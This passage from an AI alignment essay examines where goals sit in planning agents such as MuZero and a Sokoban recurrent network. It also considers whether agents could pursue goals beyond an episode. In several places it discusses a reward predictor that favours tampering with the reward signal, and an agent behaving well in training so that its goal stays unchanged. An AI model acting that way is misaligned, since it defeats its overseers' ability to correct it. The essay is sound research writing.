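Q(a) is the average return that earlier simulations estimated for the action, rescaled to between 0 and 1. P(a) is the action's policy prior, N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that took it, and N is the total for all actions. The weight w is about 1.25 and grows very slowly with N. The first term favours actions with high estimated returns, and the second favours actions with a high prior that few simulations have taken.

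Suppose the mouse's search has gone left at a fork eight times and right once. Left has an average value of 0.5 and a prior of 0.9, while right has an average value of 0.6 and a prior of 0.1. Left scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.9 × 3/9, or 0.875, and right scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.1 × 3/2, or about 0.79. The search goes left, even though right has the higher average value. If the averages don't change, it will go left four times in a row, counting this one, before it tries right a second time.

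When a simulation ends after l steps, the search estimates the return along its path as

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(l−1) r_l + γ^l v_l

and uses this to update the averages. After the last simulation, MuZero chooses an action according to how many simulations took it. The prior therefore affects the final choice as well as the order in which the search looks at things.

### What training teaches each part

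MuZero stores the games it plays and later trains on short stretches of them. Starting from a recorded state, the networks predict what will happen over the next five steps, given the actions that MuZero really took. Training then reduces the total error:

loss = Σ_k [ℓ_reward(u_k, r_k) + ℓ_value(z_k, v_k) + ℓ_policy(π_k, p_k)] + c‖θ‖²

Each ℓ measures the gap between a target and a prediction. The reward target u is the reward that MuZero received. The policy target π is the share of simulations that the search gave to each action, so the policy prior learns to imitate the results of earlier searches. The last term penalises large weights, which is one explicit source of inductive bias.

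The target for the value is less direct. In Atari games, it consists of the next ten rewards plus an estimate of everything after them:

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γ⁹u₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν₁₀

Here ν₁₀ is the value that MuZero's search estimated ten steps later. The value predictor therefore learns partly from real rewards and partly from its own earlier estimates, which the search used to compute ν₁₀.

### Three places for a goal

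The **reward predictor** comes closest to the usual picture of a goal inside a planner. If it predicts a reward of 1 for stepping onto cheese and 0 for everything else, the search has a single outcome to aim for. But it could equally have learned to predict a reward for stepping into the corner.

The **value predictor** rates the states where the search stops. When the cheese is too far for the search to reach, these ratings may depend on many local associations with wall patterns instead of a single goal.

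The **policy prior** helps determine which outcomes the search evaluates, though it doesn't evaluate them itself. Suppose the prior gives an action a probability of 0.001. The search starts every untried action with a value of 0, so even after 49 simulations this action scores only 1.25 × 0.001 × √49, or about 0.009. Any action with a rescaled value of 0.1 scores higher. A mouse with a perfect reward predictor could therefore never find the cheese on its right, if habit had made turning right so unlikely under its prior that the search never tried it. Random noise in training makes MuZero occasionally try unlikely actions, but only in the situations that training covers.

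If the wrong association sits in only one of these parts, the symptoms should differ. Here is what we might expect of a mouse that trained with cheese in the corner and then finds the cheese elsewhere:

| Part that has learned "corner" | What the mouse does | Likely effect of more search |
|---|---|---|
| Reward predictor | Goes to the corner, even past nearby cheese | Reaches the corner more reliably |
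| Value predictor | Usually eats cheese within reach of the search, and otherwise goes to the corner | Brings more cheese within reach |
| Policy prior | Considers routes to the corner first and may overlook the cheese | Gives neglected routes more chance |

The fault could also lie earlier, in the representation. If the cheese was in the corner of every training maze, the hidden state could omit the cheese without making any prediction worse, and no amount of search would then reveal it. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a version of MuZero that also had to reconstruct what it observed, which should make such omissions less likely. Its model was slightly more accurate, but it behaved much the same. However, their tasks didn't put a proxy goal in conflict with the intended one, so an omission like this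 might not have affected its behaviour.

### Why search does not impose a single goal

It's tempting to think that a planner must have one goal because its search maximises one number. A short calculation shows how little this guarantees. Suppose every step earns the same reward r, without end. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, the total return is r/(1 − 0.997), or about 333r. If a branch of the search looks five steps ahead, the estimate of this return has two parts:

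- from the reward predictor: r(1 − γ⁵)/(1 − γ) ≈ 5r
- from the value predictor: γ⁵ · r/(1 − γ) ≈ 328r

The value predictor supplies γ⁵, or about 98.5%, of the total that the search maximises, whether it has learned a single goal or many heuristics.

MuZero is trained to predict five steps ahead, but its search can go deeper. The value predictor's share of the estimated return falls slowly as search depth increases. A search with 50 simulations can look at most 50 steps ahead, and the value predictor would still supply 86% of the estimate at that depth. Its share drops below half only at 231 steps. The share is smaller near the end of an episode, because less of the return lies beyond the search. With 20 steps left, a five-step search gets 74% of its estimate from the value predictor.

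In board games, MuZero's search relies almost entirely on the value predictor to evaluate positions. There are no rewards before the end of a game, so Schrittwieser and colleagues don't train the reward predictor. They also give the search no signal that a game is over, so the value predictor has to recognise a checkmate, which AlphaZero's simulator would detect.

The search compares branches, so a term that makes up a large share of the return may have little influence on the decision. If all the branches end in states of equal value, the choice depends entirely on the rewards along the way. But small errors in the value predictor can outweigh those rewards. In the example, a branch that earns r at all five steps earns about 5r more than a branch that earns nothing. The value predictor would cancel this lead if it overrated the end of the second branch by 1.5%.

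The mouse in a maze faces a similar problem. Suppose it could reach real cheese on its fourth move, for a return of 0.991, and its value predictor wrongly predicts cheese in a corner twelve moves away, for a return of 0.967. The mouse will eat the real cheese, but if the value predictor overestimates the corner's value by another 3%, the mouse will head for the corner instead.

A value predictor could even contain different goals for different surroundings. It might give high scores to corners in mazes with brick walls and to yellow objects in mazes with hedges. The mouse would plan sensible routes in both, and each search would look like the pursuit of one outcome. Training counteracts this to some extent because it fits every score to the same quantity, the expected return. But this makes the scores consistent only in situations like those in training, where corners and yellow objects both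 led to cheese.

Real rewards also don't correct the value predictor quickly. If rewards are constant, about 97% of its ten-step training target comes from MuZero's own later estimate. Many rounds of training can still make the estimates accurate, but a wrong estimate for a rarely visited state may last a long time.

The simple-goal hypothesis is more plausible for planners that don't need a value predictor. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes one called PlaNet, which generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the predicted rewards over a fixed number of steps. Whatever PlaNet favours must therefore be stored in one place, its reward predictor. That predictor might still contain many unrelated associations, and it is unclear what it has learned.

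### How much the search contributes

The compression argument relies on the assumption that an agent with a built-in search needs to store little more than a goal. MuZero seems to store more than that. Hamrick and colleagues tested it on eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and the control of simulated bodies. They switched the search on or off at different stages and scored the results on a scale from 0% for an untrained network to 100% for full MuZero.

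| Use of the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one-step lookahead in training only) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions in training | 66.7% |
| To set the training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and to choose actions in tests | 100% |

When the agent searches throughout training but not in the tests, it acts on its policy prior alone and still scores 90.3%. Search therefore helps mainly by training the network, which by the end has stored most of what the search would add. This fits the argument that nothing in gradient descent favours leaving spare weights unused. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot (a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum), where searching during the test was sometimes crucial.

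Deep search was often unnecessary even for training. Agents whose search was limited to two steps during training still learned reasonable policies in Sokoban and Go. An agent that searches only two steps ahead has to rely on its value predictor for everything beyond that.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which examines every action in turn and ignores the policy prior. They gave it a perfect simulator, so the value predictor was the only learned part it used. Performance collapsed, and in Sokoban it was much worse than following the prior with no search. They suggest that the value predictor makes large errors about actions that MuZero rarely takes, and that the prior normally keeps the search away from those actions.

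This resembles the split Langosco and colleagues found in CoinRun, where the network that chose moves and the network that estimated values had learned different proxies. If MuZero's value predictor evaluated outcomes reliably, a search with a perfect simulator should have been able to use it. The collapse doesn't show that the value predictor had a different goal, since random errors would have the same effect. But it is evidence that we can't read MuZero's goal from its value predictor and expect that goal to apply everywhere.

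### Planning in unfamiliar situations

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether planning helps in new situations, where habits fail and planning might be expected to help most. They used Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman with generated mazes, training agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and testing them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly, up to 125 simulations per move, and larger searches sharply reduced performance. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but those agents still did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes.

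Part of the reason is that MuZero's model is less accurate for actions its agent is unlikely to choose. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained dozens of agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the models predicted for various sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences would really earn. The errors grew with the length of the sequence and were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later.

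He and colleagues tested how this affected planning by removing the value predictor from the search and estimating values by playing out random actions in the model instead. With the usual policy prior, the search still worked to some extent. With a uniform prior over actions, it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, though it did much better with a perfect model. The policy prior seems to keep the search in areas where the model is accurate, which are the areas the agent already visits.

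These results make it harder to treat MuZero as a general planner whose goal can be swapped for another. Suppose an experimenter replaced the reward predictor of a cheese-seeking mouse with one that rewarded reaching a bell. The mouse's search would still tend to follow routes to cheese, and its model might be unreliable elsewhere. The mouse could therefore fail to reach the bell even if every part that scores outcomes favoured the bell. We could easily mistake this failure for a leftover desire for cheese.

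There is a better case for learned models in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, where Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) compare two ways of learning from the same experience. One is to learn the value Q(s, a) of each action directly, by requiring that the values fit together:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)

This is the Bellman optimality equation, in which s′ is the state that follows s after action a. The other way is to learn first how the environment works and then derive the values. Let H_B be the set of value functions that satisfy the equation for every step in the data, and H_M the set that would be optimal in some environment consistent with the data. Their theorem states that

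H_M ⊆ H_B

so learning a model first never leaves more possibilities open, and it sometimes leaves fewer. The two sets are equal if the environment could follow any rules whatever, because then nothing that happens in one state is informative about another.

For example, suppose an agent has seen a rotten tree fall when pushed, and has separately crossed a stream on a fallen tree to reach food. If it then finds a rotten tree beside a stream, a good model lets it combine the two experiences and plan to push the tree over and cross. An agent that only learns values has little reason to push the tree, because it has never seen doing so lead to food.

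The team confirmed the effect in mazes of nine squares. The training data covered every maze with a single wall, but for some mazes with two walls it included only the steps along the correct path. An agent that learned values directly often chose wrongly in these two-wall mazes, while agents that learned a model and trained on its predictions chose correctly.

The theorem doesn't help with the choice between goals, because Young and colleagues assume a fixed reward function. If the cheese was in the corner of every training maze, "reward for cheese" and "reward for the corner" both fit the data perfectly, and learning more about walls and passages won't rule out either. An agent that generalises better about how the world works will be more capable, but it could still pursue either goal.

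### When more optimisation improves only the prediction

A planner can also fail to reach a goal even when we know exactly what the goal is. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined a planner that steers a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", through a maze. The planner receives a picture of the place it should reach and searches for actions that its model predicts will bring the robot closer. Nobody trained the planner with rewards, so it cannot have learned a proxy for reward.

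The planner optimises its actions in small steps. Over the first ten steps, the real distance from the goal, measured in the model's own representation, fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 30 steps it was 22.8, and after 90 it had risen to 23.4. The predicted distance kept shrinking, and the gap between the predicted and real distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Most of the extra optimisation went into finding actions that the model wrongly predicted would end close to the goal.

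Liu and colleagues then asked the model to pick the best of eight plans. It succeeded 12.0% of the time when the plans came from this long search, no better than chance, and 27.0% of the time when they came from recorded behaviour. Choosing among 100 plans from a separate network that proposes goal-directed actions, without optimising them further, gave a real distance of 20.2, which was better than the original search achieved with any amount of searching.

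This could mislead anyone trying to infer a planner's goal from its behaviour. In failed runs, 14.3% of the intermediate targets the planner set were close to a wall, compared with 7.1% in successful runs. An observer who didn't know about the picture might conclude that the ant was attracted to walls. MuZero is probably less prone to this, because its prior keeps the search close to familiar actions, but its poor results with very large searches suggest that it isn't immune.

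### Whether such a planner pursues reward

MuZero's built-in planner chooses actions using predicted reward and value. The real reward affects these choices only through training, which adjusts the predictors. If an experimenter disconnected the reward after training, the search would choose exactly the same actions. In that sense, the planner aims at whatever its predictors score highly, and whether this also maximises the real reward depends on what the predictors learned.

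They could easily learn a mixture. When the mouse gets an unexpected reward, it may be in a corner with cheese that is yellow. Training adjusts whichever features of the hidden state helped with the prediction, and nothing ensures that it credits only the cheese. The resulting scores might conflict in a maze where these features don't occur together.

In *misc questions about efficientzero*, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the reward predictor in EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that needs less experience, could learn proxies for reward and keep predicting them as the agent became more capable. He also asked why further training wouldn't correct this. He tentatively answered that the predictor could learn and keep such proxies. The tree search makes EfficientZero more transparent than an ordinary network, but the usual arguments about inner objectives still apply to its predictors. If the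 reward predictor instead generalised well, it might predict a high reward for tampering with the reward signal, and the search would then select tampering.

Another user replied that this wouldn't necessarily happen. EfficientZero would carry out a plan that led to more true reward if the plan lay within its limited horizon. It would avoid actions that merely corrupted its predictions if its model predicted that no true reward would follow, but otherwise it could take them by mistake.

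Kokotajlo also asked whether such an agent could have fixed rules of conduct, and guessed that a rule such as "never lie" would soon disappear once the agent met situations where lying led to a better predicted outcome. The user who replied saw a continuum, in which agents that look further ahead depend more on consequences. MuZero's design suggests that a rule could last longer than Kokotajlo expected. If the prior gives lying a very low probability, the search may never examine it, and if the value predictor gives low scores to whatever follows a lie, the predicted outcome won't be better. Training would remove the rule only if the agent lied often enough to learn that lying led to better results. But Kokotajlo's guess was about a highly knowledgeable agent, which might predict the benefit of lying without trying it.

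The danger of a wrong goal in a planner grows with the quality of its model, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out. Suppose a mouse's reward predictor favours the corner, which is twenty moves away, and the mouse can't revise its plan on the way. If its model is right about each move 90% of the time, the whole plan will work only 12% of the time. If the model improves to 99%, the plan will work 82% of the time, and the mouse will reach the wrong place far more often. (The figures are invented.)

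*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* also mentions evidence that AlphaZero learned human chess concepts such as king safety, and treats it as an example of a planner representing outcomes robustly. The evidence fits the heuristics hypothesis at least as well. King safety matters because it helps to win games, and a value predictor that combines many such concepts is a collection of rules of thumb. These rules all help to win in ordinary chess, and we can't tell from the evidence what would happen if they stopped helping.

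### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to test goal misgeneralisation directly in MuZero, Dreamer or Thinker, although a recent one may exist. Such a test would train the agent with the coin or cheese in one place, then move the object and see where the agent goes. The test would also examine something different in each agent. Dreamer uses its model to generate imagined experience for training, then acts on the resulting policy without a search, so it wouldn't count as planning when it chooses an action. Thinker is given a model of the environment but has to learn which imagined actions to try.

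Studies of how well planners generalise don't fill this gap. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) evaluated MuZero in generated environments, and *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) reports that MuZero generalises better when it also learns to predict its own future representations. A high score in a new environment shows that an agent can cope there, but it distinguishes between two goals only if they would lead to different behaviour there.

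The closest discussion is in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns planners that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. Such a planner can fail by proposing a bad target or by misjudging whether it can reach one. According to the paper, a better estimator reduces goal misgeneralisation because the agent can reject bad targets. But the paper presents this as a connection to research by Langosco and colleagues, and the study was not designed to test it. Such an estimator also wouldn't reject an empty corner, because the mouse can reach it.

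Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a useful tool for the missing experiment. They trained MuZero and Thinker on Sokoban, along with two agents that had no built-in planner, then trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions. For MuZero, the network predicted all five correctly 40% of the time when given only the current state and action, and 87% when also given the branch that the search had visited most. Thinker's plans were about as helpful.

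An experimenter can therefore see where a planner is heading before it moves. This would distinguish a mouse that plans to go to the corner from one that plans to reach the cheese and gets lost. It wouldn't show where the goal is stored, because any of the reward predictor, the value predictor and the prior can make the same branch win. To find out, the experimenter would have to record what each of them contributed to the branch's score, which is possible with MuZero's design but not with an ordinary network's.

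## Networks that learn to plan without being given a planner

MuZero's designers decided which of its outputs would score each branch of the search, so anyone looking for its goal can start with those outputs. When a network learns to plan without a built-in planner, researchers first have to find out how it plans. They have done this most thoroughly for a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Its plans were easy to read, but its goal is much harder to isolate because many of the weights that build the plans also determine what goal the plans serve.

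### Sokoban and extra thinking time

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 900,000 generated levels. The best, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), solved 99% of new levels of the same difficulty. Its memory carries over from one move to the next and is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Nothing in this design requires it to predict the results of its moves or compare alternatives, and the training method was model-free.

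Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. They tested the use of extra time by holding the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network went on processing the same picture. Its solve rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and measured a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. We would expect these gains if the network were working out a plan, but it could also have been using the time to apply more heuristics.

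The agent sometimes delays without any intervention. It walks in a small circle and touches no boxes, although each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Six steps reduce the reward by 0.6, while finishing a level adds 10. Pacing is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by 6 percentage points, or by less if we count the penalties that build up after a fatal push.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of these circles began within the first five moves. When they made the agent wait six steps before moving, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced circles with waits of the same length, and in at least 60% of levels the agent then followed its original route for 30 moves or more. The circling mostly seems to give the network time to improve its plan, though someone watching the agent might take it for a useless habit.

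### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside the network. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them and acted on them. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's path. Each of the main probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for a single square.

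These probes did far better than probes given the raw picture of the board. Bush's later probes for goals in Craftax failed this comparison. Together, the predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent waited for five steps, the routes became better predictions of its later behaviour. The network also revised routes that didn't work. In one level, it first formed a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer, feasible one.

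To test whether the agent acts on these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route. They edited the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the box towards the long one. The agent then solved 56% to 81% of the levels by the long route, depending on the layer edited, compared with 4% to 32% after random edits of similar size. In another 200 levels, similar edits to the agent's own path succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, compared with 28% to 34% for random edits.

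### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that the plan can be read without probes. The network they studied has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square. They identified 59 of them as *path channels*, which store the plan. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, while others store moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network can therefore plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times and in different directions.

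The network extends its plan using *kernels*, small filters that pass information between neighbouring squares. Suppose a box has to reach a target three squares down and three to the right.

1. Kernels that respond to the picture create short pieces of path next to the box and next to the target.
2. Other kernels extend these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
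3. Obstacles contribute negative numbers, which stop a path from growing through them.
4. If a path runs into a dead end, the extension kernels carry the negative numbers back along it. This weakens the path until an alternative can take over.
5. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. "Down, then right" and "right, then down" start out almost equal, and a slight bias in the weights can decide between them.

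Building a path from both ends saves time. If 12 squares need filling, two pieces that each grow by one square per step will meet after six steps instead of 12.

The network has 20 channels for box movements, although boxes can only move in four directions. One reason is that a kernel carries information only one square at a time, so similar channels in several layers let a path grow by several squares between moves. This fits Vendrov's point that training puts more pressure on saving steps than on saving weights, but not the conclusion that gradient descent won't favour search. It probably helps that the DRC is recurrent and applies the same kernels on every pass.

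### Testing the explanation

To check that the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current picture. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random set of 37 path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

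They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time for the box-movement channels and 53.2% for the agent-movement channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Editing the channels that pass on the next move worked at least 98.9% of the time, but those channels come after the planning, so editing them reveals less about it.

Another experiment tested the backtracking in step 4. The team changed negative numbers at obstacles to positive ones and checked whether the neighbouring path remained. It remained in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses. In one level, the edited network planned a route through a wall.

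The explanation also helped the team fix a failure. The network was trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and it fails on long zigzag levels when the board is larger than 15 × 15, because the numbers in the path channels fade as a path gets longer. When the team multiplied the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2, the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. Multiplying all of the network's weights didn't work as well.

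The team found path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in four more networks that they trained from different random seeds. The algorithm is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one training run, though the figures for erasing and editing channels come from a single network. The team still doesn't know what determines when the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square can change the plan for no apparent reason.

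Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI research agents without internet access a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed plans. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings from the study by Bush and colleagues, but they missed that the network extends paths from both ends. They were better at finding the plans than at explaining how the network builds them or using them to change its behaviour. This provides some independent support for the probing results, although the models behind the agents could have been trained on the original paper.

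### Planning-like behaviour in ForageWorld

The evidence is weaker in less orderly environments. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues studied model-free agents in ForageWorld, a survival game they adapted from Craftax (*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, 2025). The agent sees a 9 × 11 window of a 96 × 96 world and earns reward for keeping its health, food, drink and energy above half. It must remember where it found food, because cows run out in one place and reappear later.

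In each new world, the agent first explored in widening loops and then returned to food patches by direct routes. It tended to choose patches where it had seen more cows and met fewer predators. A linear decoder could also use the agent's memory to predict, better than chance, where the agent would be 50 to 100 steps later.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as evidence of planning, but habit could also make an agent's future position predictable. This agent regularly returned to its starting point, so its position 50 steps ahead might be decodable even if it never compared alternatives. Decoding also fell to chance without an extra training objective that required the network to predict its current position.

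The study therefore shows that a model-free agent can use memory flexibly, but the evidence that it plans comes from behaviour and decoding, whereas in Sokoban researchers edited the agent's plan and it followed the new one. Even if the foraging agent plans, it could choose patches using either a single estimate of how to survive or separate rules about cows and predators.

### Does the Sokoban network have an objective?

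In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't search in the strict sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They found no sign of two plans present at the same time, and they couldn't train a probe to read the value of a plan. The 2025 paper finds competing paths and a mechanism that chooses between them. It presents the network as a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function.

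The second claim rests on the numbers in the path channels. Targets contribute positive numbers and obstacles contribute negative ones. Both spread along the paths, and the network selects the stronger path. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to a Q function, which estimates the return from taking each action in each state. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, more cautiously say "sort of a value function".

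The caution is justified. Each step reduces the total reward, so a true Q function would give a longer path a lower value, but the path channels don't. The network usually takes the shorter path because it is finished first. Paths grow from both ends, so a path of 7 squares is complete after four extensions and a path of 13 squares after seven.

The team tested this by placing two unfinished paths in the network's memory, each with two squares missing. One would be 13 squares long when complete and the other 7. The network chose the longer path, even though the six extra pushes would reduce its reward by at least 0.6. When the longer path had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter path.

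The network's internal standard therefore differs from the training reward. It favours paths that form quickly and strongly, which in ordinary levels are usually the short ones. The difference is harmless here, and the team had to interfere with the network's memory to expose it. But researchers can trace it to particular weights, which is rarely possible.

Whether the network counts as a mesa-optimizer by this standard depends on how strictly we read Hubinger and colleagues' requirement for an internally represented objective. The network holds alternative paths, works out where pushes would lead and discards paths that fail, which supports the label. But the strength of a path partly reflects how the network built it, and two paths with the same outcome can have different strengths. There is strong evidence that the network plans, but much weaker evidence that it has a value function that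 could rate any plan on its merits.

Like the CoinRun agent, the DRC has a critic. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that it counts the active squares in the path channels, which would measure the length of a plan. But the critic doesn't choose the moves in either agent.

The same ambiguity arises in a simpler network, from before the Sokoban research, that finds a route between two points in a maze by filling in the dead ends. The blog post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes it as technically a learned optimizer, because it can connect any two points, but with too limited a range of goals to be a useful model of more capable systems.

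### Can the goal be separated from the search?

Suppose an engineer wants the Sokoban agent to push boxes into corners instead of onto targets. Several parts of the DRC make targets important:

- Eight channels mainly store where the targets are.
- Kernels that respond to the picture start backward paths at the targets.
- Negative signals stop paths from growing past the targets.
- The extension kernels, and the competition between directions, determine which path to a target wins.

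The target positions are easy to change because they differ in every level. The rule that boxes belong on targets is harder to change because it is built into the kernels that start and stop the paths. Making the network prefer longer routes would be harder still, because its preference for short ones comes from the way paths grow.

Part of the search might still work with a different goal. The extension kernels connect boxes to targets wherever they are, and Guez and colleagues found that performance fell by only 3.5% with seven boxes instead of four. If an engineer could make backward paths start from corners, the same kernels might extend them to the boxes. The engineer would also have to stop paths from starting at the targets and make the agent treat a box in a corner as finished.

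Nobody has shown that this works. The successful edits changed the agent's next move or its route, but didn't give it a new kind of destination for the boxes. In the closest attempt, the team behind the 2024 paper tried to change which target the agent would fill next. They succeeded 4.6% of the time on average, or 13.2% under a more generous way of counting. Even a success would only have changed the order in which the agent filled its usual targets. Their probe also predicted the next target poorly, so the failure doesn't prove that the network has no adjustable representation of it. Editing the path channels, which the team identified later, might work better.

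*Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), an article by the research organisation FAR.AI about the Sokoban work, describes a longer-term plan to detect mesa-optimizers automatically, understand their goals and modify them. The Sokoban research has made the most progress on understanding how a planner works. Changing its goal may require a different game, because *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes redirecting the search as infeasible in Sokoban.

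One likely obstacle is that Sokoban always rewards the same outcome, so an agent can learn to solve it without storing the goal in a form that can vary. An agent that had to arrange boxes in a different pattern in each episode would need to represent the current pattern and use that representation in its search. Craftax offers more goals, but Bush's weight transplants there seemed to strengthen separate habits rather than redirect a shared planner.

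The Sokoban network partly fits the simple-goal hypothesis, because a single procedure pursues the same kind of outcome in every level. But researchers haven't found the short, separate description of a goal that the compression argument assumes, and the network looks more like Carlsmith's messier agents. We also can't tell from these experiments which goal such a planner would learn if several fitted its training equally well, because the targets' positions varied throughout training and a rule such as "push boxes to the top-left corner" would have failed from the start.

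## Goals that reach beyond the episode, and reward itself as a goal

The Sokoban network pursues the same kind of outcome in every level, but it builds paths only for the boxes on the current board. An agent whose goal extended past the current episode would be more worrying, because it could have a reason to behave well in training just to keep training from changing that goal. Ordinary training doesn't directly reward such goals, though they could still arise. An agent could also learn to pursue reward itself in every environment, instead of cheese, coins or anything else that has earned reward so far.

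### What training on single episodes rewards

Carlsmith describes an agent that chooses once a day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The designers treat each day as an episode. If the return used in training includes only points from the same day, taking always beats giving by 1 point. An agent that has inherited nothing gets 1 for taking and 0 for giving, and one that has inherited 10 points gets 11 for taking and 10 for giving. Always giving would still earn more over many days, at 10 points a day after the first, compared with 1 a day for always taking.

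Perhaps an agent that can't tell which kind of day it is could still learn to give, since generous agents have more good days and training might credit their generosity. Carlsmith raises this possibility and leaves it open. For REINFORCE, the simple policy-gradient method, a short calculation settles the matter. Let B be the points inherited from the day before. Averaged over the actions the agent might take today, the contribution of B to the change in its weights is

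α B Σ_a π(a) ∇_θ log π(a) = α B ∇_θ Σ_a π(a) = 0

because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1. The inherited points strengthen whichever action the agent happens to take, and over many days these effects cancel out. The 1-point advantage of taking does not cancel.

Other training methods can behave differently, so Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit the designers find natural, such as a game of chess. The *incentivised episode* is the period after an action over which training penalises the agent for ignoring consequences. If training lasts six months, the incentivised episode can't be longer than that, but it can easily be longer than the designers assume. Suppose they train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game. This selects to some extent for agents that sacrifice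 early games to do better in the last one, even if the designers call each game an episode.

### A lever that pays in the next episode

Suppose pulling the lever in the mouse's maze lowers the reward in the current episode by c = 0.1 and raises the reward in the next by b = 0.3. A mouse that always pulls the lever earns 0.2 more per episode, on average, than one that never does. Whether a trained mouse pulls it depends on how it chooses its actions and what its goal covers.

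| Agent | Does it pull the lever? |
|---|---|
| Policy trained by REINFORCE on separate episodes | No, once training has discouraged it |
| Planner that pursues cheese in the current maze | No |
| Planner that pursues reward in the current episode | No |
| Planner that pursues cheese in all mazes, now and later | Yes, if it knows what the lever does and values b more than c |
| The same planner, if it expects training to change its goal when it pulls | Perhaps not |
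| Mouse with a habit of pulling levers | Yes, even if the lever is disconnected |

A built-in tree search usually can't take b into account. Designers normally set the return after the last step of an episode to zero, so the search adds up predicted rewards only as far as the end of the maze. If the best route is worth 0.6 without the lever, it is worth 0.5 with the lever. A deeper search or a perfect model of what the lever does will give the same answer, because b never enters the sum. This holds even if the reward predictor scores cheese correctly in every maze.

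The learned value function could let b in. Suppose the designers forget to mark the end of the episode, so that the training target for the last state includes the estimated value of the next maze's first state:

z = r + γV(first state of the next maze)

The value function can then learn to assign a higher value to the end of an episode if the mouse has pulled the lever, provided that the mouse's hidden state records the pull. Discounting still limits the effect. With γ = 0.9, a bonus that arrives ten moves after the pull is worth 0.3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.105, which is just enough to make the pull worthwhile. At eleven moves it is worth 0.094, and the mouse should not pull the lever. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, the bonus would still be worth 0.29 after ten moves.

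MuZero's episode boundary can fail, because its value predictor has to detect the end of an episode and could get this wrong in an unfamiliar maze. The value predictor could also learn a misleading correlation. If a mouse that pulls the lever now usually pulled it in the previous episode too, pulling will tend to occur in episodes with a bonus, and the value predictor might credit the bonus to the current pull instead of the previous one.

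### Which training methods learned to invest

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran an early experiment with this structure, which they based on the prisoner's dilemma. Their agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depended on that choice and the one before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
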